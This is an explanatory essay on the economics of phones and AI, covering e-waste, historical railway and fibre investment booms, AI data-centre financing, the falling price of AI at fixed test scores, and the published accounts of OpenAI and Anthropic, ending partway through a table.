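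Phones are a tiny part of e-waste by weight. At 200 grams each, all the smartphones shipped in 2025 weigh about 250,000 tonnes, or 0.4% of the 2022 e-waste total. Most of the rest is heavier equipment such as refrigerators, washing machines and televisions. E-waste can release mercury and other toxic substances, and the ITU estimates that all e-waste costs people and the environment $78 billion a year.

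Even rich regions with recycling laws collect much less e-waste than the amount of new equipment sold there. In 2024 the European Union collected 12.3 kilograms of e-waste per person, while companies sold 32.4 kilograms of new equipment per person (Wright, 2026, *Some 12.3 kg of e-waste per person collected in the EU*). This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because much of the equipment sold in 2024 will stay in use for years.

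Working phones are reused more than most electronics. Ellen MacArthur Foundation's *Millions of mobile phones get a second life in North America* estimates that 50% to 70% of phones in the region go to a second user. The problem is recovering their materials afterwards. The foundation thinks better recovery could yield at least $2.2 billion in critical minerals by 2040, in a region where about 2.6 billion phones will reach the end of their lives. That is about 85 cents a phone. Gold and other metals would add something, but few people will find an old phone, erase their photos and take it to a shop for so little money.

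### The devices a phone replaces

But a phone can also do the work of a camera, a music player, a satellite navigation unit and much else. *A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 degrees C target* (Grubler, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of the saving. It lists 21 devices that together draw 449 watts when switched on, compared with 5 watts for a smartphone, and concludes that the phone could reduce power use almost a hundredfold. HumanProgress, a website that promotes optimism about living standards, also reports the team's estimate that a phone can cut material use by a factor of 300.

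The paper says only that a phone "potentially substitutes" for these devices. Two-thirds of the 449 watts belong to a television, a games console and a set-top box, and plenty of people with smartphones still own all three. Without them, the other devices draw about 150 watts, which is 30 times as much as the phone. If the network uses nine times as much electricity as the handset, as it did in 2010, the advantage shrinks to about threefold. (This is crude, since some of the older devices depended on networks too.)

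Wattage also doesn't measure how long people use a device. A flatbed scanner draws 15.6 watts, but someone who scans documents for two hours a year uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours. A phone that replaces the scanner and charges at 5 watts for two hours a day uses 3.65 kilowatt-hours a year, more than a hundred times as much, though its owner does far more with it.

Whether smartphones save materials by replacing other devices depends on how many phones are sold. Cameras are a good test, because phones clearly did replace them. Manufacturers shipped about 121 million digital cameras in 2010 and about 8 million a year in the early 2020s. That is a drop of roughly 113 million cameras a year, and people buy about eleven smartphones for each camera no longer bought. Counting music players and navigation units lowers that ratio, but not enough to suggest that a typical phone replaces 20 other purchases.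 Many phone buyers had never owned those devices, and many others were replacing an older phone.

Billions of people would have wanted cameras and music players as they became richer, so phones probably do save materials compared with a world in which people bought all those devices. But that saving is measured against purchases that never happened, so total material use can still grow even if the saving is large. Even in the low-energy scenario by Grubler and his co-authors, the number of household devices rises by about 80% in richer countries by 2050 and almost triples elsewhere. They call the rebound effect the "big economic elephant in the room."

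### How far the comparison with AI holds

The phone's costs can be sorted by whether they fell outright, fell only for each unit of use, or persisted.

| Cost | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A handset that makes calls | Fell about 99.8% from 1983 to 2013 | Fell with maturity |
| Spectrum licences in Britain | Fell about 90% from the 3G auction to the 4G one | Fell, as investors became more realistic |
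| Electricity for mobile data | Fell about 98% per gigabyte in Finland, while global traffic grew 48-fold | Fell only per unit |
| Emissions from a new iPhone | Rose until the mid-2010s, then fell | Now falling per unit |
| Building networks | Returns with each generation | Persisted |
| Harm around Congolese mines | Changed form and place | Persisted |
| E-waste with no record of proper treatment | Nearly doubled from 2010 to 2022 | Grew |

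If AI followed the same pattern, the cost of a fixed task would fall steeply, the best systems would become more expensive, and the burdens on outsiders would remain until someone made an effective rule about them. The conflict-minerals law shows that attempts to make such a rule can go badly.

The comparison is weaker on who takes the financial risk. More than a billion people a year buy their own phones, and if a phone model sells badly, its maker loses part of one year's investment and tries again. With AI, a few companies buy most of the hardware before they know what customers will pay for its output. They are in much the same position as the 3G bidders, who were right about the technology and still lost billions. Unlike those bidders, who bought only permission to build, AI companies get chips and buildings for their money.

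Phones and AI chips also age differently. A three-year-old phone costs almost nothing to run, so it suits a second owner with less money. An Nvidia H100 running all year at its full 700 watts uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours. Once newer chips do the same work with much less electricity, an old one may not be worth running even if it is free.

Generating that electricity on an average power grid would emit roughly 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Nvidia has estimated that making a board with eight of these chips emits about 1.3 tonnes, or 160 kilograms per chip, so in less than a month, running a busy chip emits more than making it did. Keeping a phone for an extra year almost always reduces emissions, but keeping an AI chip longer may increase them if it delays a more efficient replacement.

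However, early replacement produces more waste. Heffernan (2026), in *Potential increase of AI-driven e-scrap higher than previously estimated*, reports on a study by the Basel Action Network, which campaigns against the dumping of toxic waste. The group counted servers and power supplies as well as chips, and found that AI could produce more e-waste than earlier estimates suggested. This waste should at least be easier to collect than old phones, since it sits in large buildings whose owners know what equipment they have.

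## Who paid for railways, fibre networks and data centres

Many investors in railways and fibre-optic networks, like the bidders in the 3G auctions, were right about the technology but still lost money. Critics of AI cite these losses as a warning, while some economists see the amount companies are now investing in AI as evidence in its favour.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer the AI sector's productivity from the spending of the largest technology companies. They assume that a company keeps investing until the last dollar it spends just breaks even. On that assumption, the investment expected in 2027 makes sense only if the sector's productivity has jumped to about 2.7 times its previous level. The inference depends on investors judging well, which British railway investors failed to do in the 1840s.

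### Two British railway booms

Britain had a railway boom in the 1830s and a larger one in the 1840s. In *This Time Is Different* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that investors in the first boom eventually earned decent returns. The lines cost far more to build than their promoters had forecast, but they also attracted more traffic.

That success encouraged the second boom, the Railway Mania. Investors could reserve a share with a deposit of around a tenth of its price, and the company demanded the rest in instalments as it built the line. Many people therefore promised more money than they had. Share prices peaked in 1845, but instalments kept falling due, and construction spending peaked two years later at about 7% of Britain's national income. By 1850, railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their value.

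Odlyzko argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have foreseen this, because they had reliable figures showing too little demand to produce the profits they expected. The investors included capable people such as Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters, but most of them ignored the figures until the new lines opened and the expected profits did not appear. Wachter and Wachter's method, applied to the spending of 1847, would have predicted a surge in railway profits that never came.

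People who invested in British railways in the 1830s did well, but those who invested in the 1840s did not. The technology was essentially the same, and the trains worked as well as their promoters had said they would. The later investors had paid for too many lines at once, some of which competed for the same passengers. Companies built 6,220 miles of line under projects that Parliament approved between 1844 and 1846, more than half the length of today's British network.

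### The American crash of 1873

American railways relied heavily on bonds. If a railway financed by shares earns less than expected, its owners get a poor dividend, but a railway that can't pay the interest on its bonds goes bankrupt.

Railways eventually offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy, according to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025). In September 1873 this oversupply brought down the bank of Jay Cooke, who had been selling bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. More than 100 railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed (Tiarsmith, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, 2026).

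When railways went bankrupt, their owners changed but the trains usually kept running, because courts appointed managers to operate the lines for the creditors. The Northern Pacific had reached only Dakota when Cooke's bank failed, but it completed its route to the Pacific coast ten years later. The United States had about 70,000 miles of railway in 1873 and more than 160,000 in 1890.

In the Fortune article *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, Liaquat Ahamed (2026), a historian who has written a book about the crash, writes that the boom before it was the last time private investors put 2% to 3% of GDP into a new kind of infrastructure.

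### The fibre boom

Between 1996 and 2001, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which the network operator WorldCom helped to spread. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, both then researchers at AT&T, checked the claim in 1998 and found that traffic was doubling roughly once a year.

Over four years, a network that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold, while one that doubles every year grows 16-fold. Engineers also found ways to send many colours of light down the same strand at once, so each cable could carry far more than its owner had planned. In 2002, some estimates put the share of American long-distance fibre in use as low as 3%.

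Telecoms crashed at the same time as internet shares. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Goldfarb and Kirsch, 2019) reports that an index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months. The fall in the Nasdaq, the stock exchange where many technology companies list their shares, erased $4.4 trillion of market value. Most of this was a loss on paper, since a falling share price does not use up labour or cable, but the work and materials that had gone into networks nobody yet needed were wasted.

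Global Crossing, which had built a network linking 27 countries, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002. An investor from Singapore later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $400 million, or less than 2% of those assets. An owner who paid so little can profit at prices that would have bankrupted the builder. Internet companies later used the cheap capacity for video and cloud computing, so the original investors in effect subsidised them.

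### How often such booms end badly

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises William Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies. Gildea found about 200 investment booms that involved building something physical, and three in four ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

British bicycle makers went through a bust in the 1890s, and American nuclear power went through one in the 1970s. Bicycles later became cheap enough for ordinary workers, while American reactors kept getting more expensive. If technologies with good and bad futures are about equally likely to go through a bust, by Bayes' rule a bust in AI shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which kind it is.

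The figures need care even when read only as odds for investors. Someone has to decide what counts as a boom, and can easily overlook a construction programme that simply paid its investors back. Booms in the same period tend to end together, as the internet and telecoms booms did, so 200 booms provide fewer than 200 independent tests. Losses measured from the peak are also those of the unluckiest buyers. Someone who bought at a third of the peak price and held through a 58% fall from the peak would still be about 26% ahead.

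Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to find out why some technologies produce bubbles and others don't. They compared 88 technologies from the past 150 years and found that bubbles were more likely when:

- the technology's future was very uncertain
- inexperienced investors could take part
- companies that specialised in the technology sold shares
- the technology made a good story

Warren and Gildea point out that AI has the third of these, and that outsiders are lending much of the money, as they did before earlier busts. The main difference they see is that AI already has paying customers. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total. Some of today's revenue comes from AI developers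 spending their investors' money, which is weaker evidence of demand than sales to ordinary customers.

### How AI compares with earlier construction booms

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, estimates the cost of building the data centres that companies have announced in the United States. A campus that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs about $41 billion. The 183 gigawatts projected by 2032 would therefore cost $7.5 trillion, and early work on later projects brings the total to $10.3 trillion. The figures for past booms below come from an earlier draft of the paper.

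| US construction boom | Period | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, if companies build what they have announced | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The last row is a projection, while the others show actual spending. Railway promoters announced many lines they never built, and some of these data centres will probably never be built either. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh put the total at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP, so the estimate rose by a quarter in six months.

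The averages also cover different periods, with 25 years for railways, including the depression after 1873, and eight years of planned growth for AI. A comparison of single years would look different, since British railway construction reached 7% of national income in 1847. The table shows that AI would be an unusually large investment even if companies built only two-thirds of what they have planned. But all four earlier networks turned out to be useful, so they can't show how often a large construction boom produces something useless.

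### Why estimates of AI's share of GDP differ

Five companies do most of the spending on AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter report that their combined capital expenditure rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, or 1.2% of US GDP. In June they gave a forecast of $755 billion for 2026, or 2.4% of GDP. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh was citing projections of more than $800 billion.

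These percentages are rough. They measure the companies' worldwide spending against the American economy alone. The totals include Amazon's warehouses and other things that have little to do with AI, but leave out xAI and several smaller data-centre owners, which together spent another $38 billion in 2025. Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years also end mid-year, and the five companies don't all account for leased equipment the same way.

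Other analysts start from different data. Epoch AI adds up American spending on data-centre construction, networking equipment and the part of computer spending that exceeds the previous trend. According to the technology news site Wccftech, the investor Paul Kedrosky began with Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $156 billion a year. He assumed that Nvidia received half of all AI capital spending, which gave $312 billion, then doubled that to allow for the effect on the rest of the economy. The result was about 2% of GDP, or 1% without the doubling.

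Spending measured as a share of GDP is also easy to confuse with a contribution to GDP. If a company spends $100 on an American data centre, including $60 on imported chips, American production rises directly by only $40, because statisticians subtract imports. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) notes that most of the high-tech hardware in American data centres is imported.

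The historical figures are no more certain. *Financed Like Utilities*, an investment newsletter, puts American railway investment near 6% of GDP in the 1880s. A chart from the investment company Vanguard, which tracks the change from the start of each boom, shows the railway boom peaking at about 1.3 percentage points. AI spending in 2026 is either well below or well above railway investment, depending on the figure used.

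### From profits to borrowed money

Until recently, the five large technology companies paid for their data centres mostly out of profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. This made AI different from the railways, because disappointing results would have lowered the companies' profits rather than bankrupted them. But Van Nieuwerburgh expects their capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026.

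The largest American technology companies are borrowing part of the money they need for AI infrastructure. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, reports that they issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with terms of more than five years. Private lenders also expect to play a large part. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outsiders will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the companies need for extra computing between 2025 and 2028.

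Meta, for example, sold 80% of its Hyperion data centre project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion towards a total cost of about $30 billion. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under five consecutive four-year leases. It can leave after any of them, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference.

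Because debt funds 90% of the site, a 10% fall in its value would wipe out the owners' stake. Meta's guarantee protects the lenders from such a fall, so much of the risk stays with Meta, even though neither the guarantee nor the future rent appears as a debt in its accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the joint venture pays at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta would have paid, which adds over $5 billion over the life of the bonds. In return, Meta can still look to investors like a software company with few debts.

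Hyperion is part of a wider pattern. The largest technology companies have about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets, according to Moody's figures that Van Nieuwerburgh cites. These companies are still much stronger financially than the railways of 1873, but anyone who judges AI's risks by their reported debts will miss a large part of what they have promised to pay.

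### Equipment that lasts five years or forty

An investor who builds too early needs the equipment to last until the customers arrive. Suppose one company spends $100 on equipment that lasts five years, and another spends $100 on equipment that lasts forty. Ignoring interest, the first has to earn $20 a year to recover its money over the equipment's life, and the second $2.50.

Interest narrows the gap because the owner of the long-lived equipment has to pay it for longer. If both companies borrow at 7% and repay in equal yearly instalments, the first pays about $24.40 a year and the second about $7.50, so the short-lived equipment has to earn a little over three times as much.

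How long equipment lasts matters most if demand is late. If customers arrive four years after the equipment is installed, equipment that lasts forty years has thirty-six left, while equipment that lasts five has only one. If customers take ten years, the company with the five-year equipment has nothing left to sell them.

Technology companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, while a fibre cable or a railway embankment can last for decades. Chips don't usually wear out that quickly, but more efficient ones soon replace them. The new owners of a bankrupt AI company might therefore get much less useful equipment than Global Crossing's did.

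Railways had short-lived parts too. Wooden ties rotted and iron rails wore out, but the cuttings, bridges and tunnels remained. A data centre also mixes short-lived and long-lived parts, but the short-lived ones make up more of its cost. Van Nieuwerburgh splits the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt campus into $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power connections. If the computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts forty, only about $2.3 billion (28%) of the original value is left after five years. If everything lasted forty years, 88% would be left.

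Even the building may not stay useful for forty years. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can now draw well over 100 and often needs liquid cooling. Many older data centres can't supply that much power or remove that much heat without expensive alterations, and today's data centres may have the same problem with later chips.

The grid connection is probably the safest part of the investment, since other companies are waiting years for one. But AEI, an American think tank, reports that in June 2026 the federal energy regulator approved a reform that aims to cut connection times to roughly 90 days. If the reform works, an existing connection will lose some of its value, although new power lines and power stations will still take a long time to build.

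Knowledge may be the longest-lasting product of spending on AI. Better models soon appear, but the methods engineers developed to train the older ones remain useful, and a mathematical proof found with AI remains valid after the chips used to find it are scrapped. Investors rarely keep this knowledge to themselves for long, because other companies copy it.

These differences affect how lenders should treat a data centre's buildings and its chips. The Hyperion bonds run until 2049, but $30 billion for two gigawatts is roughly the cost of the buildings and power connections without the chips. Technology companies have mostly bought the chips with their own money, which suits five-year equipment better than twenty-year loans would. Lenders have now begun to accept chips as security too. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now* (2026) revisits a warning by the analyst Advait Arun that data-centre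 loans depended on collateral that was losing value. By the summer, Arun was less worried that many loans would fall due at once, because companies had found longer-term lenders, but loans that outlast the equipment remained a concern.

A glut of short-lived equipment doesn't last. Unused fibre could hold down prices for a decade, but if companies stopped buying chips, much of the surplus would be obsolete within a few years. That would help surviving suppliers recover, but customers would not get the long period of cheap capacity that followed the fibre crash.

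### The case for bubbles

Some economists think society needs investors to lose money like this. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century. In the first half of each, speculators pay for new infrastructure long before it makes a profit, and many of them lose their money in a crash. In the second half, more patient companies put the infrastructure to use throughout the economy, usually after governments have brought the speculators under control.

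The economist and venture capitalist William Janeway argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that nobody can calculate in advance what a new technology will earn, so investors who insisted on a reliable forecast would never pay for it. He says a bubble lets engineers try many ideas at once without having to justify each one.

The economist Randall Morck adds a reason why this might benefit society even if investors lose. Companies invest too little in innovation because other people receive much of the benefit. Estimates of the return on research and development are typically 10% to 15% a year for the company that funds it, but well over 40% for society. If a mania makes investors too optimistic, the extra money they invest can partly make up for the usual underinvestment.

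Janeway thinks only some bubbles are useful. A bubble in technology can leave behind a network, while one in existing houses mostly raises their price. A bubble in shares also does less damage than one financed by banks, because shareholders can lose their money without bankrupting anyone else. By this standard, AI investment is the better kind of speculation, but it has been becoming more like the damaging kind as companies fund it with borrowed money instead of their own profits.

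### What a patient investor would have built

People who defend bubbles often compare the network that was built with no network at all. Suppose a fibre network costs $100 million, its investors get back only $40 million, and its users gain $90 million more than they pay. The investors lose $60 million, but society is $30 million better off. Now suppose a more patient company would have waited five years and built half as much for $50 million. If its investors got back $40 million and users gained $70 million more than they paid, society would be $60 million better off, twice the gain from the bubble.

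Perez and Janeway can reply that the patient company might never have appeared, which is hard to disprove. But the British built railways profitably in the 1830s, before the Railway Mania, so they would have had trains without it. The mania probably gave Britain many of its lines sooner, along with duplicate routes it didn't need.

A calculation like this also leaves out people who never invested. The workers who lost their jobs in the depression after 1873 had not chosen to invest in railways, and later passengers did not compensate them. Some of what is built during a bubble also stops being useful. EconoFact gives the example of American canals, which the railways made redundant, and suggests that today's language models could become redundant too.

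A bubble isn't evidence that a technology is flawed, but a technology in a bubble can still be flawed. Investors in the Electric Vehicle Company lost their money partly because its batteries were too heavy. The research firm Haver Analytics therefore overstates the case when it writes of past booms that "the presence of a bubble never meant the technology was flawed."

The argument that bubbles can be productive is also weaker for AI than it was for fibre. Unlit cable could still be used once video streaming arrived, but an idle chip loses most of its value before customers appear. If the AI boom proves useful, much of the benefit will have to come from what people do with the chips while they are new.

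### How little of the value innovators keep

Investors can lose money even when a technology is heavily used from the start, because competition passes most of the benefit on to customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus compared productivity with profits in American business between 1948 and 2001 and estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations.

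He estimates that innovators capture about 7% of an innovation's value at first, and that competition then erodes their extra profit by about a fifth each year. Most of the value arrives after rivals have copied the innovation and forced down its price, so the innovator's share of the total is much smaller than 7%.

The 2.2% is profit beyond an ordinary return on the money invested, so a company can recover its investment, earn a normal return and still keep only a small share of the value it creates. The figure is also an average across a whole economy over half a century, which Nordhaus inferred from national statistics rather than from the accounts of individual innovators. Some companies keep far more, especially if they have a patent or few competitors.

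At that rate, the AI industry would have to create about $4.5 trillion of value to earn an extra $100 billion in profit. Covello's complaint that the companies building AI aren't making enough money could therefore be right even if AI is very useful. Nvidia, which has few rivals, currently keeps a large share of the gains. Companies that sell similar models to the same customers will find that harder, since each can win business by charging less.

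## Whether AI is getting cheaper

Companies that sell similar models can win customers by charging less, so when AI becomes cheaper to run, customers should pay less. The price of a fixed job reflects those savings better than the price per token, because newer models often use more tokens per answer.

### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running each model on a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. They used the lowest price offered for each model, taken from Internet Archive copies of the website Artificial Analysis saved between April 2024 and November 2025. The token counts came from the research group Epoch AI, which had recorded them for three tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME (an American mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real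 software).

A cheaper model may simply be a worse one, so the researchers fitted an equation that separates the effect of time from the effect of the score:

ln(price) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × logit(score) + *b*₂ × *t*

Here *t* is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than a rise from 50% to 55%. *b*₂ shows how the price for a given score changes over a year. If *b*₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of *e*^1.67, or about 5.3, a year.

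The main estimates exclude any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a careful buyer would not choose it.

| Test | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall with poor-value models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| Software | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

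They summarise this as the price falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The software estimate is based on only 13 prices, and its interval includes no fall at all. Sam Altman's claim of a tenfold yearly fall and Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold one are both within the interval for science, but only Altman's is within the one for mathematics.

Earlier estimates were higher. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and by much more for some tasks. Epoch AI has since said that the study isn't ideal evidence because it didn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

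To find out how much of the fall came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The price of reaching a fixed score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. The cost of a given amount of AI computing fell by about 30% a year, which alone would cut prices by a factor of 1.4. The researchers attribute the remaining factor of about 3 (4.6 divided by 1.4) to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

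The threefold figure applies to the best-value models, not the typical one. Across all the open-weight models, the price of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone would produce. The researchers suggest that some developers were aiming for speed or for abilities that these tests don't measure.

Prices also fell much faster for difficult work. Among models with the highest science scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. This may be because a job gets cheaper quickly when AI has only just become able to do it, and more slowly once small models can do it too. Suppose a new job costs $100, and its price falls 31-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in each of the next two. After three years it would cost about $1.12, compared with about a third of a cent if the first year's rate had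 continued.

### Why the best models cost more to run

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The price of achieving a fixed score can fall even as this cost rises.

Suppose the best model of one year scores 50% on a test, using a million tokens that cost $10. A year later, tokens from an equally good model cost $2 per million, so a customer who is satisfied with 50% pays a fifth as much. Tokens from the new best model also cost $2 per million, but it reasons for much longer, using 30 million tokens to score 70%. That costs $60, six times what the best score cost a year earlier.

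Some of the apparent technical progress therefore comes from higher spending. On the science test, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues allowed for the rising cost of running the models. Higher spending explained much less of the improvement in mathematics and software. On the mathematics test, a model that cost 10 cents to run could match a score that had cost $1 to reach about three months earlier.

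Achieving the highest scores can be very expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 on each ARC puzzle to get o3's best result in 2024, and running some models on the software test now costs thousands of dollars. The researchers worry that such costs will keep university groups from testing the best models, and that fewer people will be able to afford to use them.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

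An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the price of a token fell tenfold, an agent that used 30 times as many tokens would still cost three times as much per task as the chatbot did at the old price.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Horizons have grown exponentially for years. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether costs had grown even faster. If so, the longest horizons might be like the speeds of Formula 1 cars, which are technically possible but too expensive for most people.

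Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows as its spending limit rises. Dividing the spending limit by the horizon gives the cost of work that would take a person an hour. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more on tasks near the limit of their ability. GPT-5's cost rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. An attempt at a task of that length costs $525, and half of the attempts fail.

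Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He also warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1, which was expensive.

A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. Successful attempts at tasks near each model's horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share had not risen as the models improved. The horizon still doubled about every three months when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

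The two analyses differ mainly because METR's chart gives every task the same spending limit. Raising the limit lets a model finish a few very long tasks, which lengthens its estimated horizon. Ord therefore divides a limit large enough for an expensive four-hour task by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half. Under his method, GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its typical successful attempt at a task of that length cost $1.29.

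The reply has the better method, because it estimates what models used rather than the most they were allowed to use. But 3% is too low a price for finished work, because it leaves out failed attempts, which are expensive with some reasoning models, and the time people need to check the results. Suppose a two-hour task costs $240 at an engineer's rate, and an AI attempt costs $7.20. If half the attempts fail and failures cost the same as successes, the computing costs $14.40 per finished task. If the engineer also spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, that adds $60. The total is about 31% of the human price, and most of it pays for checking.

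Epoch AI made a different objection in February 2026. Each model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the comparison could not measure how much cheaper the same work became later. On the FrontierMath problems, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score eight months later for about a third of the cost, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. At the rates Epoch AI considers plausible, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

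Much of the disagreement comes from what each comparison holds fixed.

| Source | What stays the same | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, all scores | The test and the score | 5 to 10 times cheaper each year |
| Epoch AI | The test and the score | About 3 times cheaper in eight months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best scores | The test only | 3 to 18 times more expensive each year |
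| Ord | Neither, since newer models get longer tasks | Cost per human hour may be rising |
| The reply to Ord | Neither, since newer models get longer tasks | About 3% of the human price, with no clear rise |

The last three rows apply to a company that wants AI to do a job as soon as it becomes possible, and the first two to one that can wait a year.

### When the price falls but the cost doesn't

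All the figures for fixed scores use prices, and a supplier can cut its price without cutting its costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest token prices are below the cost of serving customers, and that private lenders are covering the difference. Such pricing could distort the estimates by Gundlach and his co-authors, who used the cheapest supplier of each model. If a supplier's cost and price both start at $10, and the cost falls to $4 while the price falls to $2, the price has fallen fivefold but the cost only 2.5-fold.

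Subsidies can exaggerate the fall in AI prices for a year or two, but they can't explain it for long. If costs stayed the same while prices fell fivefold a year, a supplier that began by charging its cost would be charging less than 1% of that cost after three years.

A shrinking profit margin has a similar effect. Suppose a model costs $2 to run and sells for $10, a margin of 80%. If a competitor forces the margin down to 40%, the price falls to $3.33, a threefold drop with no technical progress. This seems to have happened in mathematics, where the price of achieving a fixed score fell 11.7-fold a year across all models but only 4.7-fold for open-weight ones. The price of achieving a middling science score also dropped suddenly for proprietary models but not for open-weight ones. A company can cut its margin to 40% only once, so this part of the fall is unlikely to continue at the same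 rate.

Test scores can also exaggerate the fall in cost, because developers can train a small model on material that resembles a popular test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks the inflated scores of distilled models may explain part of the measured fall. If a cheap model scores 60% but is only as useful as an older model that scored 50%, comparing it with older models that scored 60% exaggerates how much cheaper useful work has become. Epoch AI also expects a limit to how small a generally capable agent can be, which would slow the fall in cost.

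### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts show

Company accounts help show whether prices cover the cost of running the models. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion providing its services, mostly on inference, according to the Chinese financial news article 龙 (2026), *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. That left a gross margin of 39%, up from 33% a year earlier.

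OpenAI's customers therefore paid more in total than it cost to serve them, and the rising margin is evidence that the company wasn't cutting prices by accepting less profit on each sale. PitchBook's claim could still be true, because some products can lose money even when the average margin is positive.

OpenAI also spent $8.6 billion on research and development that quarter, including the training of new models, and made an operating loss of $9.3 billion. Without that spending, it would still have lost about $0.7 billion, because its other expenses, such as marketing and administration, were larger than its gross profit.

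OpenAI's research spending has grown about as fast as its revenue. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported on the company's audited accounts for 2025. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, gives revenue of $13.1 billion and research spending of $19.2 billion for that year, or about $1.47 on research for every dollar of revenue. Of the research spending, $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, presumably for computing. In early 2026, OpenAI spent about $1.51 on research for every dollar of revenue.

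Anthropic's accounts don't separate training from serving as clearly, but its revenue now exceeds its total computing and infrastructure costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, the company's revenue was less than 70 cents for every dollar of these costs. The table combines figures from Tully, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction, and the third-quarter costs from the ratio of revenue to costs.

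| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of computing |
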